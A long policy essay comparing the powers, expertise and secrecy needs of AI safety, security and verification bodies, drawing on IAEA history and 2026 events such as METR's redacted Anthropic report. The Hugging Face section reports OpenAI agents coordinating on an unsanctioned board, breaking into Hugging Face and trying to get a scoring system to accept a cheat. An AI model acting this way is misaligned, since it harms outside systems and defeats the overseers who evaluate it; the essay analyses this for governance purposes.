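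In a paper for the network, Canada's institute argues for sharing test material as openly as possible, but would withhold data on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber dangers, as well as methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. Such material could help an attacker, and developers could train their models on leaked test questions.

Suppose British testers find a way of phrasing requests that makes an American model explain how to grow a dangerous virus. They can tell the developer, but if they also tell every member of the network, many more people will know the phrasing before the developer has fixed the problem. If they report only that the model failed, the other institutes cannot repeat the test and have to trust the British result.

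The American order adds another obstacle, because its cyber tests are classified and the government's access to models comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure rules. The United States could tell its partners that a model had crossed the NSA's threshold, but perhaps not what the threshold was or how the model had performed. Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States already exchange secret intelligence through Five Eyes, so they might share more among themselves. Kenya and Singapore would then receive the guidance documents while those four countries discussed the results. Such an alliance would be useful, but a poor basis for an agency that expects all its members to trust the same evidence.

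China is even further from joining the network. NIST says that CAISI takes part partly to "counter authoritarian influence", which does little to encourage Beijing to join. The American and Chinese governments can still exchange testing methods directly, as Bessent proposed before the November talks in Shenzhen. For example, they could agree on how to test whether a model resists being shut down, and neither would have to show the other a secret model or a list of pathogens.

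## How the three functions differ in powers, expertise and secrecy

The case against a single AI agency is that safety, security and verification need different legal powers, specialists and degrees of secrecy, so a body designed for one function would do the others badly. National institutes test models by agreement with developers and share their methods freely. An inspector checking a treaty limit could not depend on the developer's agreement, and an official who reviewed how a company guards its weights could share almost none of the findings.

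Of the three differences, the one in secrecy is best supported by events in 2026. The case for a difference in expertise is weaker, because the same few people have already done work that belongs to more than one function.

### Powers

A safety standard can be advisory, in which case the body that writes it needs no power over anyone, only enough expertise that national regulators want to adopt the standard. If the standard is a condition of release, someone must be able to keep a product off the market. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that use AI. The FDA has a strong hold over manufacturers because they cannot sell a device without giving it evidence that the device is safe and effective. It can also recall a device later or withdraw permission to sell it. More than 1,250 such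 devices had received permission by early 2025.

Under voluntary testing, the tester cannot require a developer to submit a model. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic still says it values its work with the institute, but the company decides which models that work covers.

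The security function needs authority over a company's premises and staff for as long as the model's weights are worth stealing. This includes the power to make the company cut a network connection or take an employee off a project. A power to block release isn't enough, because the weights can be stolen months earlier. Advice often won't be enough either. The company will often want less protection than the public does, because it pays for the protection while much of the harm from a stolen model falls on other people.

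Verification needs a right of access that the inspected party cannot refuse. Otherwise, a refusal proves little, because an honest company may turn inspectors away to protect its trade secrets. Once a company has given up the right to refuse, turning inspectors away is itself a breach.

METR, the research organisation whose evaluators Amodei wants inside AI companies, lacked such a right when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason. METR could tell the public what had happened, but it could not insist on finishing the check.

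The three functions need different powers, though some overlap. The right to enter a company and examine its models, which verification requires, would also serve safety testing. It would not be enough for security, because a right to inspect does not include the power to order a company to vet its staff. A treaty could grant each power separately, but many governments that would welcome advice on safety would refuse inspectors.

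### Expertise

The three functions need different skills, and few people could do all of the work well. Model evaluators know how to bring out a model's abilities and how to tell a real success from a trick. Counter-intelligence officers study people, such as an employee with sudden debts or a visitor who asks too many questions. Network specialists look for ways files could leave the building. Data centre inspectors have to count chips, read power meters and recognise a broken seal.

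METR's experience shows that skilled evaluators can have trouble with security. In August, METR (2026) described two incidents. In March, an attacker stole a digital key to publicly available models and used credits worth about $600,000 over three weeks. Staff were slow to notice, partly because their evaluations often involve heavy use and odd error messages. In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's systems. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed some outputs from sensitive models. An outside researcher found the flaw, and METR believes the attackers did not. It has since hired a security lead.

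According to METR (2026), its staff also give each unreleased model an animal codename, and only the researchers evaluating the model can see its outputs. New staff practise answering awkward questions and learn not to confirm even that METR lacks access to a model, since a listener could work out by elimination which models it does have. These precautions did not prevent a researcher's faulty app from exposing the key in March. An agency that tested secret models would therefore need network specialists to protect itself, even if it never inspected anyone else's security. Lehane wants federal standards for assessors to cover their security as well as their qualifications.

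Evaluation and verification have more in common. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. An inspector enforcing Amodei's proposed speed limit would want much of the same information.

The work took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. An agency that repeated it twice a year at ten companies would need 550 person-weeks a year, or about a dozen full-time people. Finding a dozen qualified people whom every government trusted would be hard, but splitting them between two agencies would not make it easier.

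METR's evaluators would be the wrong people to find a hidden data centre or decide whether someone had tampered with a chip, so an agency would need separate teams for that work. But many organisations employ specialists who could not do one another's jobs, so differences in expertise do not by themselves rule out a single agency.

### Secrecy

Safety findings help most when developers share them widely, because companies train their models in similar ways and a fault in one model may also exist in others. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic, within days, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had caused trouble outside the test.

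Security findings must be kept from rivals at least until the weakness is fixed. After that, others can learn from the mistake, as they can from METR's account of its stolen key. Descriptions of defences still in use stay sensitive for much longer.

Verifiers have to convince a rival that the rules are being followed, even though security measures are meant to keep that rival out. Yes-or-no compliance tests are one attempt to do this without giving the rival access, but they suit only questions that a machine can answer from the records.

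Results of tests for biological or cyber capability are an exception to the rule that safety findings should be shared. If a model passes a test on making a pathogen, the testers have a correct answer to a question an attacker might ask. The specialist's marking can be just as dangerous, because notes on the model's errors can show how to correct them. An agency could announce that the model had crossed a threshold, but it should not publish the answers. Cyber tests can also do damage while running, as OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered.

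Companies also treat some of the most useful safety information as secret. METR sorts the data it receives into four grades, and the most sensitive grade contains both details of how companies design and train their models and reports of internal incidents, which other developers most need to see.

Even help with safety can expose secrets. Hatz describes a 2024 study by Ding of how the United States cooperated on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. In AI, rival governments could easily share a form for reporting incidents, but a system that monitors a model's reasoning would be harder to share because it might reveal how the model works.

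### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

METR published its findings on 5 November 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

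Readers cannot check these conclusions themselves. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) it removed “a majority of the evidence we found most informative”. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

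Anthropic has a serious reason for not publishing the evidence. Competitors would learn which methods are improving fastest and so what to work on, which could add to the acceleration that METR was measuring. But governments could not base a speed limit on evidence that only the company and its evaluator had seen. Under a treaty that allowed progress at up to 1.5 times the earlier rate, Anthropic would comply at 1.3 times and be far over the limit at 3 times, and another government would have to rely on METR's judgement to know which was true.

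Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic on 27 November for the full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December. She accepted that the redactions make it “hard for others to verify METR’s work” and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026), in a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day that a reason for not publishing the material did not justify withholding it from a committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

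Byrne's distinction is sound, and an international agency would need to make it too. The agency would find it harder to apply, because a report sent in confidence to 180 governments is unlikely to stay secret the way a document can when one committee keeps it in a locked room.

METR could still disagree with Anthropic in public. In a second document of 5 November, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. METR could describe every redaction that mattered to this review. For its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had likewise seen five passages that the public version left out.

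These cases suggest that an evaluator can publish most of what matters about whether a model is dangerous. Publishing as much about the speed of a company's research is much harder, because the best evidence is largely trade secrets.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but depended on the company's goodwill for access. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work. An agency with a legal right of access would not have to worry about companies shutting it out, though its staff might still receive job offers.

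### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a “breach of trust”. The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI says the dismissals “were not about safety concerns or speaking out”.

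The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. The two accounts may also conflict less than they seem to. Someone whose job is to talk to evaluators can still break a rule about how to do it, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against staff who embarrass it.

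Security officers treat any unauthorised disclosure as a leak, even if the recipient is trustworthy, whereas an evaluator's or inspector's best source may be an employee who speaks frankly. Interviews and whistleblowing are also among the few verification methods that governments could use soon. Employees who think they could lose their jobs for using the wrong channel may keep quiet even about things they are free to discuss.

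Clear rules would reduce this conflict. An agreement could name the inspectors staff may talk to, set up a secure channel and forbid companies from punishing anyone for using it properly. The company would still want to limit what its staff could disclose, and the agency would need to settle those limits before an inspection began.

The table summarises the comparison so far.

| Function | Powers | Expertise | Secrecy |
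|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | None if standards are advice; power to block a model if they are compulsory | Model evaluators, with specialists in fields such as biology | Share widely, except for dangerous test material and trade secrets |
| Security | Authority over premises, networks and staff | Counter-intelligence officers and network specialists | Keep from rivals; share lessons after repairs |
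| Verification | Access that the inspected party cannot refuse | Inspectors of chips and data centres, plus evaluators if the limit concerns capability | Convince a rival while revealing little |

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the incident and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in August. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

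If an international agency with a department for each function had existed during the Hugging Face incident, its security department would probably have heard first, from Hugging Face. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then. It could have reported an intrusion to the agency, but not that the intruder was a misbehaving AI model.

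The safety department would have had no obvious reason to get involved until somebody made that connection. If the security department had kept the report to itself, as it normally should when a weakness hasn't been fixed, making the connection might have taken even longer.

Existing reporting rules were unclear even to legislators. On 4 September 2026, Chi Onwurah, the chair of the House of Commons science committee, sent a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, asking the British government what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether they were adequate. Five days later, Lehane backed requiring companies to promptly notify, in writing, organisations whose protected systems their models had broken into. Such a duty would help, but a company can report only the break-ins it knows about.

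The security department could have demanded system records from both companies and ordered them to isolate the affected machines, if governments had given it that authority. It would also have had to look for other victims, since OpenAI later said the incident had compromised credentials on four other platforms. The department could have warned those platforms privately and published an account after everyone had made repairs.

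The safety department would have wanted to know why the agents did it and whether they might do it again. METR argues that investigators of such incidents need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

METR had much less than that. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that the three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. Greenblatt's text of the same title (2026) notes that OpenAI also chose the period for them to examine, 7 to 13 July. This excluded earlier episodes during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which a security department would also have wanted to investigate.

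The three investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, far more than they could read in the time. To analyse the material, they relied heavily on an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the incident. Other safety investigators would face the same difficulty, because a right to see every record is of limited use if they can't read them all or trust an AI to do it.

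Even so, the public learned a good deal from the investigation. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts METR's figure with the earlier belief that only one or two agents had attacked the company directly. OpenAI had first said the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Greenblatt reports that they found a way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. This is more worrying because the agents put most of their effort into deceiving the system that judged them.

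METR could publish all this because OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. Anthropic had allowed a wider investigation but removed most of the key evidence, whereas OpenAI allowed a narrower one and let METR publish most of what it found. This suggests that a company can protect its secrets as effectively by limiting an investigation as by editing the report. An agency's safety department would therefore need the power to decide what it investigates, as well as a right to publish.

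The verification department might have had nothing to do, because no international limit applied and a cap on training compute would not have covered models that OpenAI had already trained. If an agreement had restricted the internal use of unreleased models, the department could have investigated, because one of the models was an unreleased research prototype. It could have demanded records of when and where OpenAI ran the prototype, and published only whether the company had complied.

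Verification would have mattered much more if the victim had been Chinese. The Chinese government would have wanted to know whether the American government had ordered the attack. The transcripts, which include the agents' raw reasoning, could have helped show that no person ordered it. But METR considers such hidden reasoning sensitive, and the Chinese government might have suspected that someone had edited the files. A summary by the safety department could satisfy readers who trusted the agency, but the verification department would have to convince a government that trusted neither the agency nor OpenAI.

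### Shared access

METR wants incident investigators to have much the same access that inspectors would need to check a limit on capability or on the speed of automated research. Both need to know which models exist and how the company uses them. One team could collect this evidence for both purposes, so that fewer outsiders would see the company's secrets.

METR's investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, and the company invited them back twice when the data proved inadequate. It might be less helpful if it knew that the evidence could lead to penalties. An inspector with a right of access would not need an invitation, but an engineer who might freely explain a fault to a safety investigator would probably want a lawyer present if the same notes were going to the people who enforce the treaty.

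## Whether one agency should hold all three functions

Most proposals for an international AI body would have it set safety standards, and many would have it verify compliance, but hardly any would give it a direct role in protecting model weights. The table shows who would carry out each function in twelve of these proposals.

| Proposal | Safety | Security | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | International | International | International |
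| Ho and colleagues, 2023 | International | Companies | International, possibly |
| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | National, to an international standard | National, to an international standard | International for states, national for companies |
| Hassabis, October 2023 | International | Not mentioned | International, eventually |
| UN advisory body, 2024 | International | Not mentioned | International, if the risks grow |
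| Belfield, 2024 | National tests, international standards | National, with shared standards | International |
| Brundage, June 2025 | International | International | International |
| China, July 2025 | International | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | International | National, as advice only | International |
| Leaders' call, September 2026 | International | Not mentioned | International |
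| OpenAI, September 2026 | International, optional | National | National |
| Amodei, 2026 | National | Companies, under national law | National |

Nine of the twelve proposals put safety mainly at the international level, probably because governments give up little by accepting a standard they may ignore. Nine also include some international verification, but three of those postpone it or make it conditional, and Trager and colleagues would mostly check governments, not companies. Only OpenAI's 2023 proposal and Brundage's would give an international body a direct role in security.

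The answers also depend on who is making the proposal. Only the latest plans from OpenAI and Amodei assign verification to national governments with no role for an international body, and none of the three plans from governments or the UN mentions security. The UN's new scientific panel and dialogue exclude military AI, as Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) points out. That may have made them easier to create, but an inspectorate that excluded military AI would have the same gap as Trager and colleagues' plan for civilian AI.

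### The bargain behind the IAEA

*Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?* (Law and Ho, 2023) refers to the IAEA's task of promoting nuclear technology while preventing its military use. Hatz counts Law and Ho among the scholars who think that software would be harder to monitor than nuclear material and that governments should not simply copy an existing institution. Parts of the IAEA's arrangement might still suit AI, especially its exchange of aid for inspection.

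*Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?* (Hibbs 2017) says that technical aid is the main reason the great majority of members belong to the agency. Soon after the Non-Proliferation Treaty increased the need for inspections, countries with and without advanced nuclear technology agreed that spending on safeguards and on aid should grow together. Between 1970 and 1994, the yearly safeguards budget rose from $1.2 million to about $100 million, and the aid fund grew from about $5 million to about $50 million.

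An AI agency could offer computing power and training on similar terms. Most countries have no frontier developer to inspect, so they would give up little to get the aid, and their votes could help secure funding for inspectors. But the United States and China, whose consent matters most, do not need the aid. Iran accepted extra inspections in 2015 in return for sanctions relief from governments, which the IAEA could not have granted. An inspectorate can therefore rely on others to provide the benefits, as it would under Belfield's plan for chips.

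A single agency would also save work. Belfield expects companies to resist giving the same information to several testing institutes in slightly different forms. A company could instead declare a training run once, and from that declaration safety staff could learn which model to test, inspectors how many chips to look for, and security staff which building holds the weights. Recruitment might be easier too. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) suggests that technical experts may prefer an organisation with an inspiring purpose to one that only polices.

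One historian in RJISSF's *Roundtable 15 24* found the IAEA's dual mandate “not paradoxical at all”. On this account, the agency deliberately made itself the main supplier of radioactive materials, standards and guidelines in its early years, to create a body of nuclear law on which the industry could grow. Promoting the industry gave the agency influence over the rules. An AI agency that supplied computing power could likewise require recipients to follow its safety standards.

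### Conflicts between promoting and policing

Hibbs is not convinced by critics of the IAEA who say that an agency cannot honestly both promote a technology and police it. In 2006 he attended a four-day IAEA seminar for countries interested in nuclear power. Before the seminar, a delegate from East Africa told him that his country planned to have a plant in ten years. Afterwards, the delegate said it would need thirty. This is only an anecdote, but the seminar was evidently not a sales pitch for nuclear power.

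The conflict is more serious when a country that receives aid comes under suspicion. After the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, members argued over whether the agency should help with Iran's Arak reactor. An AI agency might likewise help a country build a data centre and then suspect it of hiding training runs there, so its inspectors would be accusing a country their colleagues had helped. If separate bodies handled aid and inspection, governments would still have to decide whether to continue the aid, but the inspectors' employer would have less reason to play down the suspicion.

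Linking the budgets also makes it harder to expand inspections quickly. In 2017 the IAEA spent €135 million on safeguards and €90 million on aid. If members insisted on that ratio, every extra €3 million for inspectors would require another €2 million for aid. An AI agency might suddenly need many more inspectors if someone found a new way to hide training, and it could not easily wait for members to agree on matching aid.

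A dispute over inspections can also damage the agency's other work. A government that breaks with an AI agency over a suspected site may stop reporting incidents to it, even though other countries need the warnings. A leak by one department would make companies wary of every department. A laboratory might let advisers study its defences if they were there only to advise, but hesitate if the same agency employed inspectors from a rival country.

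Combining the functions has done little to strengthen the IAEA's weaker ones. Its safety staff worked in the same organisation as safeguards inspectors, who had treaty powers, but did not gain those powers. The agency's founders expected it to inspect plants for safety much as it does for safeguards. Hibbs reports that it gave up this aim in the 1970s because no treaty obliged states to accept safety inspections. The agency had also tried since the 1960s to make its safety standards binding, but its board never agreed.

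### What inspectors found and could not enforce

*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) examines how the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) dealt with accusations against Iran, Syria and Russia.

Iran began a secret nuclear programme in the late 1990s, and an Iranian opposition group exposed it in 2002. IAEA inspectors then found Iran in violation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the agency reported it to the Security Council. Sanctions followed, and in the nuclear deal of 2015 Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. IAEA reports showed that Iran at first kept to the deal but later reduced its compliance. The inspectors could establish what was happening at the sites they visited, but they could not keep either government in the agreement.

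Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but continued to use chemical weapons. The OPCW suspended Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia's veto protected it from tougher measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council and faced American sanctions, but the OPCW opened no official investigation because it considered the evidence “insufficiently substantiated”.

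Separating the functions would probably not have prevented these failures, because vetoes, refusals and withdrawals can defeat any verification body, whatever else it does. Wasil and colleagues also describe New START, an arms control treaty under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces. The treaty involved no aid programme or safety standards, yet Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine.

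Having no inspectors is worse. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal system for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff while a party to it. Western intelligence agencies learned the programme's scale only after scientists began defecting in 1989. In Iran too, outsiders with inside knowledge gave the first public warning. These cases suggest that an AI agency would need a safe way for employees to contact it, however governments arranged its departments.

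The problems that combining functions does cause are smaller: disputes over aid, linked budgets and the danger that a quarrel or leak in one department will affect the others. They justify designing an agency carefully, but avoiding them would not make a great power obey the agency.

### Iran since June 2025

In June 2025, Brundage pointed out that the IAEA's reputation had not prevented war with Iran. He also described a "last mile" problem: inspectors can detect large-scale enrichment more easily than they can discover whether a government has decided to build a bomb. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had made that decision. It might be similarly hard to tell whether an AI company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its automated research.

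Verification may also be too slow for AI. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a weapon, so that other governments would have time to negotiate if it changed course. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes in AI could take hours, minutes or even seconds, though he stresses that nobody knows. He suggests that trusted AI auditors might eventually help inspectors keep up.

Iran has since lost trust in the agency. It suspended cooperation under a law of July 2025, citing security concerns and the IAEA's failure to condemn the strikes, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). In November 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman accused the agency of one-sided reports. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports that Iran also complained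 about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency's information must stay confidential.

Verification has suffered severely. Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. The IAEA's guidelines call for checking such material every month, but the agency has been unable to check it since the strikes. It also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared just before the strikes. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the strikes began. In November, four Western governments complained that the agency had “lost continuity of knowledge” about the stockpile for a year and a half (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

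None of these complaints concerns the IAEA's work on promotion or safety, so an agency that only did verification would have faced them too. But they point to a difficulty for AI treaties that rely on military force. Scher and colleagues want states to declare their large data centres and would allow strikes on AI hardware as a last resort. A government that feared an attack would be reluctant to make a declaration that could be used to choose targets.

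### Separate departments or separate bodies

An agency could hold all three functions and put barriers between its departments. The IAEA's experience suggests writing these barriers into legal agreements. Hibbs explains that the IAEA's safeguards staff have considerable autonomy, within strict limits, because its legal agreements spell out their duties, whereas its other programmes are more exposed to bargaining with member states. A state could sign separate agreements with an AI agency on testing and inspections, each with its own confidentiality rules, and a dispute under one would not automatically end the other.

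The departments would still share a director and a budget, so members could keep bargaining over aid and inspection together. The barriers between departments would also need an exception for emergencies like the Hugging Face break-in, when security staff would have to consult safety staff.

Separate bodies would strengthen the barriers. Hatz reports that some scholars expect several overlapping institutions to govern AI, with none in overall charge. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* advises the UN against creating an overly broad agency without a specific mandate.

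Separate verification and testing bodies could share a small amount of data and keep the rest to themselves. Suppose a company declares a training run on 20,000 chips and receives a registration number for it. The verification body knows the site and the number of chips, while the testing body knows the model and its test results. If a model arrives for testing without a number, or with the number of a run much too small to have produced it, the testing body can alert the verification body without revealing how the model performed. Neither body needs to know how the company guards its model weights, so oversight of that security could remain with the company's national regulator.

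Separate bodies suit the functions' different needs for secrecy better than a single agency does. Their main weakness is that governments might favour whichever body suited them. Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects the disagreements between the United States, the European Union and China about regulation to carry over into new institutions, and more institutions would give those disagreements more places to arise.

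### Starting with standards and adding inspection later

Several proposals would begin with the easier work. Hassabis put scientific reports before audits, and Belfield would progress in five phases from shared tests to data centre visits. Others would move faster. Gomes describes a 2025 proposal by Robinson for immediate talks between the United States and China, leading to an initial UN-convened agency by 2028.

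The IAEA gained safeguards powers over time, which shows that an international body can do so. The agency's first safeguards rules, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty then made inspections compulsory for most countries. After the discoveries in Iraq and a crisis over North Korea in the 1990s, states gave the agency further legal authority. This expansion took more than three decades and depended on a treaty and alarming events.

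However, the IAEA's Statute provided for inspectors as well as standards from the start, and the functions that began as advisory have mostly remained so. After Chernobyl, states adopted a convention on nuclear safety but gave the agency no authority to verify compliance with it. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, the agency's staff proposed that states formally commit to hosting safety reviews, but powerful states defeated the proposal. States did agree to a stronger convention on nuclear security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the new rules did not come into force until about fifteen years after the attacks.

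The Biological Weapons Convention is an even less encouraging precedent. It entered into force in 1975 without inspections, and its support office has three full-time staff. Experts began studying how to add inspections in 1991, and the United States rejected the resulting proposal in 2001. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States objected that inspections might expose proprietary information and that a violator could still hide work at undeclared sites. AI companies and governments already make both arguments.

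Founders of an AI body could therefore start with standards but include a right of inspection in its charter, to take effect once members agreed on a limit worth checking. Members would still have to negotiate the limit, but they would already have agreed to inspections. Given its present policy, the United States might refuse to join a body with such a clause. A body without the clause would be easier to create, but judging by the nuclear and biological cases, its members would probably add inspectors only after a serious scare, if at all.

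### Critics of the nuclear model

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), Afina and Lewis praise the IAEA's safeguards but think nothing similar would work for AI. They object that AI is software and that there was then no hard scientific evidence that it could cause a catastrophe. Belfield answers much the same objections.

They would rather have regulators release AI products in stages, much as the US Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines. They do see a use for an international agency that gathers evidence, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. It could be new or part of an existing body such as the International Telecommunication Union, which regularly revises its rules for radio. Using an existing body would save time, but the Carnegie Endowment reports that elections for the union's leadership have become increasingly contentious as governments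 disagree over how to regulate the internet.

Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, gives the best reply to the claim that nuclear technology was easier to govern in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence*. She points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where peaceful use ended and dangerous use began, a line that governments and experts had to negotiate. The founders of the nuclear system were also as unsure of the future as policymakers are about AI, and several doubted that they could stop the weapons from spreading. States adopted the controls they could agree on, even though more foolproof ones were available.

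Her history weakens the argument that governments must agree about AI's dangers before they can build an agency, but it does not make software easier to detect. Rost adds that inspectors can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people who built them, whereas a test of an AI model can show only that it has an ability, never that it lacks one. The nuclear method therefore works much better for a compute cap, which inspectors can check partly by counting chips, than for a safety test. An agency that both checked caps and ran safety tests would have to report the two kinds of results very differently, or governments might trust a passed safety test as much as a chip count.
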